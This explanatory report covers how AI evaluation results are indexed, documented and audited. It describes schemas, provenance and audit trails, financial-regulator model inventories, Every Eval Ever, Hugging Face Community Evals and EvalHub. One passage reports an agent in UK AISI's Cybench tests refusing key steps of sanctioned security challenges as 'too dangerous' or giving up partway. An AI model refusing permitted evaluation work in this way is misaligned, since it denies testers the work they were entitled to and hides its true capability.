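# Centralised Repositories for AI Evaluation Results: Indexing, Provenance and Audit Trails

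## What an evaluation repository holds

An evaluation repository is a searchable collection of records from tests of AI systems. Each record covers one test of one system and holds the score, the test conditions and an account of where the result came from. Companies that build or buy AI, research groups and public authorities all keep such repositories. Most of the systems they cover are large language models, which produce text in reply to text, or agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or code interpreter to work through a task over many steps.

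Each score in an evaluation repository takes up only a few bytes. Nearly everything else is there to help people who did not run the test work out what the score means, and most of the field's terms refer to parts of this supporting information.

### The vocabulary of a test

An evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system an input and applies a rule to the output to judge how well it did. This roughly follows the definition in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A benchmark is a named, fixed set of test items that different people can run on different systems. MMLU, for example, is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law and US history. People use the two words loosely. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European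 Union, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks in its guide *Best Practice* (2026). It notes in a footnote that others call that set a benchmark and use "evaluation" only for the whole activity of testing.

A metric is a rule that turns many graded answers into one number. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of items a system got right. An agent's behaviour varies from one attempt to the next, so testers often let it try each item several times and then have to decide what to count. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts and gets three tries, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%. A tester could truthfully publish either figure for the same agent.

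A harness is the software that runs a test. It sends each item to the model, collects the answer and scores it. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the number of harnesses at more than two dozen; HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI are three widely used ones. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can act as an agent. (Anthropic's guide also calls this an "agent harness".) The choice of scaffold can change a score substantially. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists results on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in the Claude Code scaffold and 42.2% in CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 did better in CORE-Agent, scoring 51.1% there and 42.2% in Claude Code. A record that names only the model therefore omits an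 important part of what was tested.

A run is one execution of a test on one system under one set of conditions. It produces a transcript, the full sequence of messages, tool calls and outputs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides an agent's log into inputs (everything the agent had before it acted, including its instructions and tools), execution (its reasoning, tool calls and errors at each step) and outputs (including the final submission and the grading). Metadata is information about the run, such as the time, the model's name and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process).

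A schema is the fixed list of fields, types and rules that every record follows. The schema by Batzner and colleagues includes a field for whether higher or lower scores are better. They give the example of a score of 0.31, which is good if the metric measures toxicity, where lower is better, but poor if it measures the share of coding problems solved on the first try.

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file or a piece of text, and it changes if the content changes. Two people can compare hashes to check whether they have the same content. When Batzner and colleagues reran HELM's Entity-Matching benchmark using HELM's own recipe, none of the hashes of their test items matched the official ones. The rows of the underlying data had changed order somewhere in the processing software, so the recipe had picked different items. The two scores had the same label but measured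 performance on different questions.

### One score, from the run to the index

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a good example in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. Several of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. They ran Cybench, a benchmark of 40 professional-level security challenges in which an agent has to break into something and find a hidden string of text, called the flag. The agent tried each challenge ten times, for a total of 400 attempts. Its scaffold let it alternate between thought and action in a loop and provided tools for running commands and Python code. It could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. An attempt succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct flag, and the score is the average of the 400 outcomes.

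The team used Inspect, UK AISI's own harness, which writes a log file for every task it runs. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log records the task, model, settings, aggregate results, token usage and every sample with its input, output, target answer and score. These files can reach several gigabytes, so Inspect lets a reader load only the header, which contains the metadata and averages. The log also has a status field, which is worth checking first because Inspect writes a log even when a run crashes, so a file full of plausible scores may come from a test that stopped halfway.

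The log is in Inspect's own format, which other harnesses do not share, so someone has to translate it into a common schema before it can be stored with results from elsewhere. Every Eval Ever, a shared schema with a public repository, has a converter for this. The converter takes the start time from the log's statistics, the harness version from the list of installed software and the scores from the results. It also replaces a generic model name such as "GPT-4o mini" with the dated version where the log contains one. It produces a summary file with a unique identifier and, if the log has individual samples, a companion file with one line per item. The summary can record the companion file's location, number of rows and hash, so a later reader can check that the two files still match.

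The last component is the index, a searchable list of which records exist and where each one is. The simplest index is a table. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes a function that reads a folder of Inspect logs into a table with one row per log file. The example table has nine rows and 51 columns. A colleague who wants every Cybench run on a particular model can filter the rows and then open the matching log files.

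The scores on these security tests were lower than the team had expected, and the researchers could not have investigated why from an average alone. When they read transcripts of the failures, they found the agent declining key steps, often as "too dangerous", or giving up partway. A security agency needs to know whether a model is unable to break into a system or refuses to, and either can produce a low score. The refusals were harder to count than to find. A search for words like "sorry" and "dangerous" caught a few but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways.

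LLaMA 65B, a Meta model from 2023, had two published MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, traced the gap after a long investigation to the evaluation harnesses, HELM for the higher score and lm-eval-harness for the lower. A field naming the harness beside each score would have spared them most of that work. A score of zero can also mislead. Batzner and colleagues found that a model called Pythia had official scores of zero on a reasoning benchmark because its stored answers were empty. When they ran the model themselves, it produced answers, mostly bad ones, and scored low but above zero.

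### Neighbouring collections

Several other kinds of collection look like evaluation repositories, and some of them share the name.

A leaderboard ranks systems by score. It may draw on a repository, and a repository may take in results from leaderboards, as Every Eval Ever does. But a ranking requires only one number per system, and public leaderboards have tended to export little metadata beyond it. The distinction is unclear in practice. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) counts HELM, Chatbot Arena and the Open LLM Leaderboard as benchmark repositories, but notes that only some such collections release details on individual items, and not in a standard structure. A reasonable working test for a repository is whether a visitor can trace a score back to the run that produced it.

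A model inventory lists the AI systems that an organisation owns or uses, typically with a purpose and a responsible person for each. An evaluation repository has one entry for each evaluation run, so a system listed once in the inventory may have hundreds of entries in the repository, or none if nobody has tested it.

Experiment trackers are closer to an evaluation repository. MLflow, a common one, logs the settings and results of developers' experiments while they train and adjust a model, and much of what it stores would fit in an evaluation record. Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, say MLflow is strong at tracing a result's lineage within a single project but was not designed to combine results from many outside tools, or to serve several parties with different rights to see them.

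The name "evaluation repository" is most confusing when it refers to a library of tests. UK AISI introduces *Inspect Evals* as a "repository of community contributed LLM evaluations", and Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* uses the same word. The library contains the code and thousands of questions for running Cybench, MMLU and dozens of other tests through Inspect, but not models' results on them.

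An operational log records real customers' requests and the answers they get. It can be hard to distinguish from a test transcript, and Dubois and colleagues use "log" for both. But in a test, somebody chose the item and decided beforehand what would count as success, whereas a customer's request has no predefined correct answer. Incident databases record harms that have already happened and trace them back to the systems involved. They are good for learning what can go wrong but poor for learning how often, because they leave out uneventful cases. The Cybench record covers all 400 attempts, successful or not, so it can be used to calculate a success rate.

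### Provenance and audit trail

Every record has two histories, which people often confuse. Provenance describes how a score was produced: who ran the test, on which system, from which inputs and by which process. An audit trail lists in time order what people did with the record, including who created it, who changed or approved it, and who relied on it.

An example in Inspect's documentation shows the difference between provenance and an audit trail. When a run finishes, the log holds the model, the task, the settings and a score for each item. This information is provenance. Later, a reviewer named Anthony finds a bug in the model that did the grading and corrects one item's score to 0.95. Inspect keeps the original value, adds the new one with Anthony's name and reason, and recalculates the averages. In a companion example, Alice finishes a quality check and changes the log's tag from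 "needs_qa" to "qa_passed", also with her name and a reason. Both changes are entries in the audit trail. If a release committee then cites the score in its decision to launch a product, that citation is a third entry, probably kept in the committee's own files.

A score can have complete provenance but no record of what people did to it afterwards, and a score with a careful list of approvals can lack any record of the settings that produced it. Inspect's naming is confusing because its code stores the author and reason for an edit under the label "provenance". Inspect also does not require edits to be recorded. Its editing functions write these entries, but the same documentation also shows how to load a log, alter it directly and save it again.

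### Who keeps them, and what for

Inside an organisation, the people who consult the results are usually those who ran the tests. UK AISI has what Dubois and colleagues call a global log archive, and their study of refusals used 1,247 transcripts from it, covering four models and 15 security challenges. Companies that build products on other firms' models have a more commercial reason to keep past scores. Anthropic says a team with a fixed bank of tasks can track cost, speed and error rates over time, and can move to a new model in days while competitors without tests spend weeks checking it. Anthropic bases this on its own and its customers' experience, not on a measured result.

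Researchers want to compare results from different teams and avoid paying for the same test twice. Every Eval Ever had gathered about 230,000 results by May 2026. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning them all would cost roughly $221,000 with a mid-priced model, $368,000 with an expensive one, and $4,000 with a very cheap one, though they consider the last figure unrealistic. These estimates assume 1,000 short questions per benchmark and exclude agents and repeated runs, so the true cost is probably much higher. Researchers also want to reanalyse old results for purposes the original testers did not foresee, so they press for individual answers as well as averages.

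Public authorities have to be able to defend decisions based on results that somebody else may have produced. The EU's AI Act obliges every member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox by August 2027, a supervised setting in which companies test AI systems together with the authority before putting them on the market. Buscemi and colleagues, who are building software for these sandboxes and took part in a pilot, drew up 11 requirements from the law, talks with authorities and their own experience as testers. Results from different tools should be in one machine-readable format so that an authority can compare companies' cases. The authority must also be able to check that nobody altered a result between the test and the official report. Access has to differ by party, because the company has no right to read the authority's internal deliberations and the authority may have no right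 to see the details of the company's model. A hospital or a bank may be unable to let test data leave its own computers, so the whole system has to run there and still produce records in the same format as everyone else's.

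## Why organisations keep one index of results

An organisation with two or three AI systems can probably manage well enough by leaving each test result with the team that produced it. There are four main arguments for a single index. When a decision is due, people cannot find results that are scattered across teams. Some risks show up only when someone looks at all of an organisation's systems together, because many of them may run on the same model. People can reuse a stored result instead of running the test again. And when a test or a model turns out to be faulty, someone has to find every decision that relied on it.

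Some of these claims are stronger than others. Avoiding repeated tests saves little when the tests are simple, but tracing a fault without an index is very hard. All four claims concern the index, so an organisation could accept them and still leave the files where they are.

### Finding a result in time

Launches and contract renewals have deadlines, and a test result found a week late cannot inform the decision. Public results give some idea of how scattered this kind of evidence can be. Batzner and colleagues counted 31 reporting formats among the results they gathered for Every Eval Ever. Many came from academic papers, which software cannot easily read because each paper lays out its results differently. Cleaning up such results for a large analysis can take weeks, and a launch committee usually cannot wait that long.

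A manager with five systems can ask around for results in an afternoon, and the colleague who ran a test can also explain what the score means, which the manager could not learn from an index. Asking works less well once that colleague has left. It is also a poor way to discover that a test never happened, because if nobody replies, the manager cannot tell whether the system is untested or the right person missed the email. If somebody regularly compares an index with the organisation's list of systems, they can see which systems have no recorded results.

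Gaps matter because organisations do act on incomplete evidence. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), US banking regulators accept that a bank with an urgent business need may start using a model before it has finished validation, the process of checking that the model performs as expected. They advise the bank to explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and to consider controls, such as restricting its use. The bank can do this only if someone there knows that the validation is unfinished.

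A harder objection is that a committee could find a score quickly and still not know whether it applies to the system it is about to approve. In 98% of the rows in Every Eval Ever, the service that ran the model is missing or marked as unknown. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, appears in only 23% of rows when each of the 31 formats counts equally. An index makes scores easier to find, but whoever writes the records has to supply these details.

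### Many systems on one model

Suppose one team in a company builds a customer chatbot, another builds a tool that sorts insurance claims, and a third builds a tool that summarises contracts, all using the same model. Each system passes its own team's tests. Then the model's supplier releases an update that makes the model worse at reading dates. All three systems get worse at once, and no single team has the information to see why.

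Banks have had guidance on such risks for years, because a bank's credit and pricing models may draw on the same data or assumptions. In the United States the main text was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it in April 2026 with the guidance quoted above, known as SR 26-2. The regulators advise banks to assess model risk for each model and in aggregate. They define aggregate risk to include dependencies between models, shared data and assumptions, and anything else that could affect several models at once.

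A bank needs a model inventory to see that kind of risk. The regulators describe a comprehensive inventory of models in use or under development as "common industry practice". They let the level of detail vary with the complexity of the models, as long as there is enough information to understand the risks individually and in aggregate. They don't say how many banks keep an inventory, so "common" is their judgement. They are also describing lists of models, so this is weaker evidence about lists of test results.

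SR 26-2 gives large American banks advice on listing their credit-scoring models, but it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it does not cover the chatbot in the example. Banks do not yet have official advice written specifically for listing language models. For tools outside the guidance's scope, the regulators tell banks to let their existing risk management practices determine the controls. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they state that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. They add in a footnote that they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a companion bulletin from the regulator of national banks, the agencies say they will soon request information on how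 banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises the country's banks and insurers, has been more specific. Its *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027. Austin and Ariganello (2026), in *Client Advisory*, explain that it replaces a 2017 guideline for deposit-taking institutions. The new guideline also applies to insurers, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods.

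OSFI expects each institution to survey itself periodically for models, including those it buys from vendors, and to keep at least six pieces of information on every one it finds: an ID, a name with a description, a risk rating, an owner, a developer and an origin, such as in-house or vendor. If a model carries more than negligible risk, it goes into the inventory proper, and the institution adds eleven more:

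- the model's version, its deployment date, its data sources and the other things it depends on;
- its reviewer, its approver, its approved uses and its limitations;
- its monitoring status and the dates of its latest and next reviews.

The dependencies field would connect the chatbot, the claims tool and the contract tool. OSFI also wants retired models to stay in the inventory for a reasonable period, which is sensible because a decision can outlast the model that informed it.

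None of the seventeen fields is a test score. The latest review date shows that someone examined the model, and the limitations field may contain some of what they found, but the results are stored elsewhere. An institution could therefore follow E-23's list exactly and still have no index of evaluation results. It would have a model ID and a version, which are the two things it needs to connect such an index to its inventory.

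Singapore has gone furthest in covering newer kinds of AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its final guidelines on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents. Requirements on oversight and risk management systems start in October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle start a year later. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS will consult the industry again in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents.

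The inventory was part of the Singapore plan from the start. MLex (2025) summarised the draft of November 2025 as setting expectations for "firm-wide AI inventories", alongside risk assessments and controls. A group of 24 banks, insurers and other firms then worked with MAS on a practical handbook. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes one of the handbook's four parts as covering how to identify where a firm uses AI, assess the importance of the risks and build an inventory. Canada follows much the same order. The most important contrast here is with the United States, where a bank could leave every chatbot off its inventory without departing from SR 26-2.

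The claim that risk must be seen across systems has two weak points. First, products that share a model don't necessarily share every failure. The gap between Claude Opus 4.5's scores in two scaffolds suggests that such products can behave very differently, so a risk manager can use a list of shared dependencies only to decide where to look. Second, the list may be incomplete, because the US regulators warn that vendors may withhold the code, data or methods behind a product. A company that buys two products from different suppliers may never learn that both use the same model, and will then record them in its inventory as independent systems.

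### What a stored result saves

Batzner and colleagues estimate the cost of rerunning everything in Every Eval Ever, which covers about 230,000 pairs of a model and a benchmark. They assume that each benchmark has 1,000 items, with 100 tokens of input and 20 tokens of output per item, so one evaluation takes 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. Many tests also use a second model to grade the answers, which they estimate adds 60%, bringing the totals to 160,000 and 32,000. They multiply these totals by the price of tokens to get the cost of one evaluation, then multiply that by 230,000 to get the total cost.

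| Assumption | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of one evaluation | Cost of all 230,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very cheap model, no judge | $0.10 / $0.40 | $0.018 | $4,140 |
| Mid-priced model, with judge | $3 / $15 | $0.96 | $220,800 |
| Expensive model, with judge | $5 / $25 | $1.60 | $368,000 |

Batzner and colleagues think even the highest total is far too low. Besides agents and repeated runs, they leave out models that reason at length before answering, long benchmarks, failed attempts, running the code that models write, and paying people to label answers. They expect these to raise the cost by orders of magnitude.

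The third column is more useful to a single organisation than the fourth. On the middle assumption, a company that runs 100 short tests on a model pays about $96, far less than the cost of the staff time spent maintaining an index. Agent tests can cost much more. Dubois and colleagues' Cybench run could use up to a billion tokens across its 400 attempts. Even if all of them were input tokens at the middle price, they would cost $3,000, more than 3,000 times the cost of the short test in the table. Most attempts probably stopped well short of the limit, but the gap is so wide that the saving from an index clearly depends on the kind of test an organisation runs.

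Stored results also lose value quickly. In May 2026, GPT-4o had the most results in Every Eval Ever, at 4,443, followed by GPT-4, which is even older. These results are useful for studying how models have changed, but a company choosing a model for a new product saves nothing by looking up scores for models it would not buy.

An organisation may get more from an audit if it keeps the test. In *AI Evaluation Authorities*, Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024) say that auditors typically perform an audit of an AI system once and then discard it. Some of them worked at IQT Labs, part of a not-for-profit investor serving the US national security community, where each audit covered a single system and took several months. One audit was of four versions of RoBERTa, a family of language models. People downloaded those versions about 27 million times in one month of 2023, so auditors working at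 that pace could not have checked what people built with them.

The team made a reusable test from one part of the RoBERTa audit, in which the original auditors examined how well the models recognise names in text. The test runs automatically on any suitable model and measures whether the model is equally good at recognising names common in different languages. Chadda and colleagues used it to compare three other models in one report, which gives the date of the tests so that later versions of a model can be compared with earlier ones. They keep the list of names secret and publish only summary findings, because developers who could see the names might train their models on them.

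The old RoBERTa scores would have been very little help in judging those three models, but running the old test on them produced new scores for all three. An index of results that also links to the tests therefore supports both kinds of saving. Chadda and colleagues call converting the audit nontrivial but do not quantify the effort, so it is unclear how many reuses would justify it. Their suggestion that such tests could prevent real harm is more speculative. They point to three incidents on Facebook that faulty name recognition might explain, but they had no access to Facebook's systems and could not confirm the cause.

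### Forty systems and a broken scorer

Suppose an insurer has 40 AI systems built on three models: 17 on model A, 14 on model B and 9 on model C. One of its tests sends a model 1,000 requests for another customer's personal details and measures the percentage it refuses. Model B refused 96%. The insurer's approval committee requires 95% for systems that deal with the public and 90% for internal ones, so it approved both kinds of system on model B.

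Months later an engineer notices that the scorer, the part of the harness that grades the answers, counted empty replies as refusals. Model B had timed out on 300 of the 1,000 requests. It had refused 660 of the other 700, or 94.3%.

The committee has to decide which approvals to reopen. If the insurer keeps no lists, someone has to write to the owners of 40 systems and hope that each remembers what the approval was based on. With an inventory like OSFI's, someone can find the 14 systems built on model B within minutes by searching the dependencies field. That is a big improvement, but the list includes five systems that never relied on the faulty score: three had tests that people graded by hand, and two handle no customer data. It also omits three systems that did rely on the score. They are built on model A, but a checking tool built on model B screens their replies, and the committee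 approved them because the checker had scored so well.

Now suppose the insurer has an index of evaluation runs, and each approval cites the runs it relied on. The engineer looks up the runs that used the faulty scorer, then finds the twelve approvals that cite them. Nine are for systems on model B and three are for systems on model A. Seven of these systems deal with the public and no longer meet the 95% requirement. The other five are internal and still meet theirs, at least on the 700 requests that model B answered. Model B's true score would be 96% if it had refused all of the other 300 and 66% if it had refused none. So all twelve approvals are in doubt until the insurer reruns those 300 requests.

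The search by model found 14 systems and the search by approval found 12, but only nine systems appeared on both lists. Someone with only the first list would have no reason to suspect that anything was wrong with it.

The example works only if the committee writes down which runs it relied on at the time of each decision, and an index of results cannot ensure that it does. Without those notes, the engineer can find the faulty scores but not the people who used them. A warning on the record only partly solves this problem. Batzner and colleagues propose a procedure for Every Eval Ever in which maintainers would mark a faulty record as retracted and give a reason. This would warn the next person who opens the record, but the committee that read the score last spring has no reason to open it again.

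Pythia's official zeros, which came from empty answers, show that scores can go wrong in much this way, but a few known cases are not enough to establish how often it happens. An organisation whose worst AI failure would be a clumsy meeting summary may reasonably accept the risk. The insurer has more to lose, and reusing results has also made it more vulnerable, since twelve approvals went wrong together because twelve teams relied on the same existing score. As an index helps teams avoid more repeated tests, more decisions depend on each result, and the organisation has a greater need to be able to trace them.

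### Paperwork and old results

The people best able to fill in the records are usually busy building the systems. Financial firms in Canada raised a similar complaint. In the letter accompanying *Guideline E-23*, OSFI reports that stakeholders found its definition of a model too broad. The regulator kept the definition "intentionally broad" and replied that institutions should manage each model in proportion to its risk. The shorter list of six fields for low-risk models reduces the work, but a firm still has to find every model before it can decide which ones are low-risk.

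Software can fill in much of the record for a test result. Batzner and colleagues wrote their converters because they consider reformatting logs by hand a large barrier to adoption. But a converter cannot determine why the team ran the test or what decision depends on it, so people mainly have to fill in a few fields that require some thought.

Those are also the fields that people are most likely to fill in just to complete the form. Chadda and colleagues warn that guidelines which explain what to test but not how to test it invite "superficial box-checking", and a compulsory form can have the same effect. If a team doesn't know the temperature setting and the form won't accept a blank, someone will type a plausible number. Every Eval Ever avoids this by requiring few fields and letting contributors leave unknown settings out, which partly explains its many gaps. A gap is better than an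 invented value because a reader can see it and ask about it. An organisation can also pick a few records at random each quarter and ask the teams for the log behind each one, which will soon expose records that nobody can back up.

Old results are a more serious problem, because people are more likely to rely on them as the index improves. A manager with a deadline finds a two-year-old score in seconds and stops looking, although the supplier has since changed the model. The date on a record may not show that the result is old. The Every Eval Ever schema requires the date the record was created, but the date of the test is optional. If a contributor copies a score from a 2023 paper into the repository in 2026, the record may have only the 2026 date, and a reader who sorts by that date will see it among the newest results.

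OSFI requires a next review date for models, and an organisation could similarly give each test result a date after which nobody may rely on it without checking. Comparing versions would catch more outdated results. If the index holds the version that the team tested and the inventory holds the version now in use, a program can compare the two every night and flag each result for which they differ.

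## Central stores and shared indexes

People use "centralised" for two ways of storing files under a single index. In a central store, one host keeps all the records and their supporting files in one place. With a shared index, only the list is central, and the files stay with whoever produced them.

| | Central store | Shared index |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Covers everything in the files, down to single answers | Covers only the fields that someone copied into the index |
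| Control | The host decides what stays | Each owner decides what stays, and the index's host decides what to list |
| Security | There is one system to protect, but a break-in exposes everything | A break-in exposes one team's files, but every team needs good security |
| Cost | Mostly converting files to one format | Mostly chasing files that their owners have moved or deleted |
| If the host withdraws | Everything goes, unless someone has a copy | The files remain, but people can't find them until someone rebuilds the index |

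The difference in search matters most when someone has an unexpected question. UK AISI's researchers read their agent's transcripts and learned that it was refusing security tasks. A company could look for the same problem in all its systems with one search over a central store. With a shared index, it could list the runs with low scores, but someone would then have to ask each team for its transcripts, and some teams would have deleted them.

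Storage is rarely the main expense, because people's time costs more under either design. If 1,000 agent tests each leave a 2-gigabyte log, the total is two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

Sometimes a law or contract determines whether an organisation can put its results in a central store or only list them in a shared index. A hospital that has to keep its test data in-house can contribute an index entry but not the files. Even the entry may need care, because a competitor could use the name of an unreleased product and the date of its safety test to predict the launch.

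### Every Eval Ever as a central store

Every Eval Ever is a central store for public results. It is a project of the EvalEval Coalition, a research group hosted jointly by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI. The project started in February 2026, according to the coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. IBM Research says the researchers who lead it come from institutions including IBM, Hugging Face and the Technical University of Munich.

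A contributor usually starts with a log or a published table of scores. The project has converters for HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI, and volunteers have written others for public leaderboards. The contributor uploads the converted file and opens a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can accept or reject. A validation program checks that the required fields are present and hold the right type of value, and that any companion files exist. It also warns of likely duplicates. A core maintainer then reviews the file and adds it to the store. Because the program checks only the form of a record, a file with 84.8 typed instead of 48.8 will still pass, and the maintainer has to notice the mistake.

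In their June 2026 paper, Batzner and colleagues report 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks and 31 source formats. The model count is too high because it counts names rather than distinct models. Their list of the most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" (610 results) and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" (604), as well as one for "Human" (545). The benchmark count needs similar caution, since IBM Research notes that many of the benchmarks are variations on popular ones.

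The coalition also runs a website that presents results from the store with notes on how well each one is documented. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, this site covered 5,816 models, 632 single benchmarks and 101,955 results in June 2026, compared with about 229,000 results in the store. The site probably leaves out many results, because merging duplicate names could explain some of the drop in models but not the absence of more than half the results. Anyone who cites the size of Every Eval Ever should say which count they are using and its date.

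Most of the store's results (162,616, or 71%) come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and another 12% come from Hugging Face. So the project has mainly collected numbers that were already public, and any test settings a paper left out are missing from the store too.

Core maintainers look after the store, release new versions of the schema and have the final say on contested proposals. People become maintainers by contributing several times and gaining the community's acceptance. Maintainers make small changes to the schema themselves, such as adding an optional field, but a change that would break existing software needs a public proposal. Someone describes the problem and a proposed solution in the project's online forum, where contributors and volunteer experts discuss it until they resolve their disagreements. The maintainers then accept, modify, defer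 or decline the proposal. If they can't reach consensus, the majority decides and the change log records the dissenting views. Records already in the store stay valid under the version of the schema they arrived with, so nobody has to resubmit old results.

Outsiders can therefore comment on these decisions but cannot vote on them. That is normal for a volunteer software project, but an AI company might be less comfortable with it if the store became the main public source of its models' scores. When the paper appeared, nobody had disputed any of the data, so the project's rules for handling disputes were untested.

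### Community Evals as a shared index

Hugging Face launched Community Evals in the same month, with the opposite design. Each model on its site has its own folder, which holds the model's scores in a small YAML text file. Each benchmark has a page that gathers the scores from all the models' folders and ranks them. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the file needs only the benchmark, the task within it and the score. The date, a link to the source and notes on the set-up are optional.

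Anyone can propose a score for any model by opening a pull request on the model's folder. While the proposal is open, the score appears on the model's page with a "community" label and counts towards the benchmark's ranking. The model's owner can accept the proposal. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* reports that the owner can also close it or hide the result.

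This power can bias the index. Suppose a developer reports a score of 71 for its own model, and three outside testers propose 69, 64 and 58. The four scores average 65.5. If the developer closes the two lowest proposals, readers see only 71 and 69, which average 70, and an independent tester appears to confirm the developer's score. Both remaining scores may be accurate, but owners have more reason to close low scores than high ones, so the errors don't cancel out as the index grows.

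Hugging Face keeps a version history of the score files, so readers can look for removed scores, but only model by model. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* lists what the company's software returns for each score on a benchmark's page: the rank, model, value, submitter, source and a few other details. There is no field for withdrawn scores, so a model whose owner has closed every outside result looks the same in the rankings as a model that no outsider has tested.

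Page owners need some protection, because without it anyone could put a made-up score on a competitor's page and the owner could only complain. In Every Eval Ever, a developer can contest a record and the maintainers can mark it as disputed, but it stays in the store. Hugging Face could come close to this by listing closed proposals on the benchmark's page with the owner's reason for closing them.

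Hugging Face calls its system "decentralized", which is true of the scores but not of every other part. Anyone can write the configuration file for a new benchmark, but during the current trial period Hugging Face must add the benchmark to an approved list before it counts as official. All the folders and benchmark pages are on the company's servers. The index also cannot include a model without a folder on the site, which excludes many commercial models available only through their developer's own service. GPT-4o, the model with the most results in Every Eval Ever, is one of these.

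### How the two systems connect

The coalition has built a converter that sends results from Every Eval Ever to Community Evals. It takes the benchmark, task, score and date from each record, writes the short YAML file and adds a link back to the full record. Someone who sees a score of 96.8 on a model's page can follow the link to find out which harness produced it and with what settings, if the record includes them.

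Before it proposes anything, the converter reads the scores already in the model's folder and in open proposals. It skips a score that is already there and flags a conflict if it finds a different score for the same task. It also lists the models that have no folder on Hugging Face. The user then reviews the files, and the converter opens pull requests only after the user types a confirmation.

The EvalEval Coalition sees the two systems as complementary because Hugging Face shows scores where people choose models, and Every Eval Ever keeps the details needed to interpret them. An owner can hide a score that came from Every Eval Ever but can't remove the full record from the central store. Hiding the score also hides the link to that record, so readers have to think to check the central store themselves.

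The converter handles only four benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K), so it can't convert most of the results in the store yet.

### EvalHub inside an organisation

Companies are unlikely to publish test results for unreleased products, so they need their own systems for storing them. EvalHub is an open-source platform that runs tests on language models and stores the results. Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary that sells business software, includes it in its OpenShift AI product.

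Red Hat's *Evaluate LLMs with EvalHub* describes how a user submits a job that names a model and one or more benchmarks. EvalHub runs each benchmark separately, collects the scores and saves them in a database. It can also send them to MLflow, an experiment tracker. Because EvalHub runs the tests itself, it can create the basic record without anyone filling in a form. But a test by an outside contractor won't appear unless the contractor also uses EvalHub.

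Red Hat (2026) acknowledges that people can overwrite or delete MLflow records. EvalHub can therefore also pack the result files at the end of a run into a container artefact, a package in a standard format that companies use to distribute software. It sends the package to a registry, a server that stores such packages. Each file is a separate layer of the package, so readers can fetch only the files they need. Red Hat calls the artefacts "immutable" because a package's full address includes a hash of its contents and so matches only that exact version.

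EvalHub then writes the address into the MLflow record. People search MLflow for a particular model or version of a test, then use the address to fetch the evidence from the registry. In the terms of the table above, the registry is a central store and MLflow is its index. Because the two are separate, someone who has the address can still fetch the evidence when MLflow is down. If they have lost the address, they may be able to work it out, because by default EvalHub labels each package with a hash of the job's number and the benchmark's details.

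All this depends on an export that is off by default and that a team has to request in each job's configuration. Without it, the results exist only in databases that people can change. EvalHub has a command that permanently deletes a job from its database, and Red Hat warns that the results will then no longer be available for auditing. An exported package should survive, since the command doesn't touch the registry. A company that wants to rely on its records could put the export in a standard template and restrict who can use the delete command.

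A company with one installation of EvalHub may still lack a single index, because the platform separates its users into tenants, such as departments or projects, and each request covers only one tenant. Users can filter the list of jobs by status, name, tag, owner or MLflow experiment, but not by model. If the insurer with the broken scorer used EvalHub, its engineer could not request every run on model B at once. They would have to search MLflow, or filter each tenant's jobs by tag and rely on the tenants having tagged them in the same way.

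### When a host withdraws

Papers with Code was for years a standard place to look up the best published score on a machine-learning benchmark. It linked research papers to their code and kept tables of results. Its owner, Meta, closed it in July 2025. CodeSOTA, a site that hopes to replace it, dates the closure to 24–25 July, based on user reports. After the closure, neither the tables nor the interface that let other software query them was maintained.

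The data remained available after the site closed. Coursera, citing a blog post by Robert Stojnic, one of the site's creators, describes a collection of more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards under a CC BY-SA licence, which lets anyone copy and republish the material if they credit the source and keep the same terms. The paperswithcode Archive, a page on Hugging Face, now has five datasets from the site, including its evaluation tables and about 300,000 links between papers and code. Historians of machine learning have probably lost little, but the archive can't be used to find today's best scores because nobody is adding new results to it.

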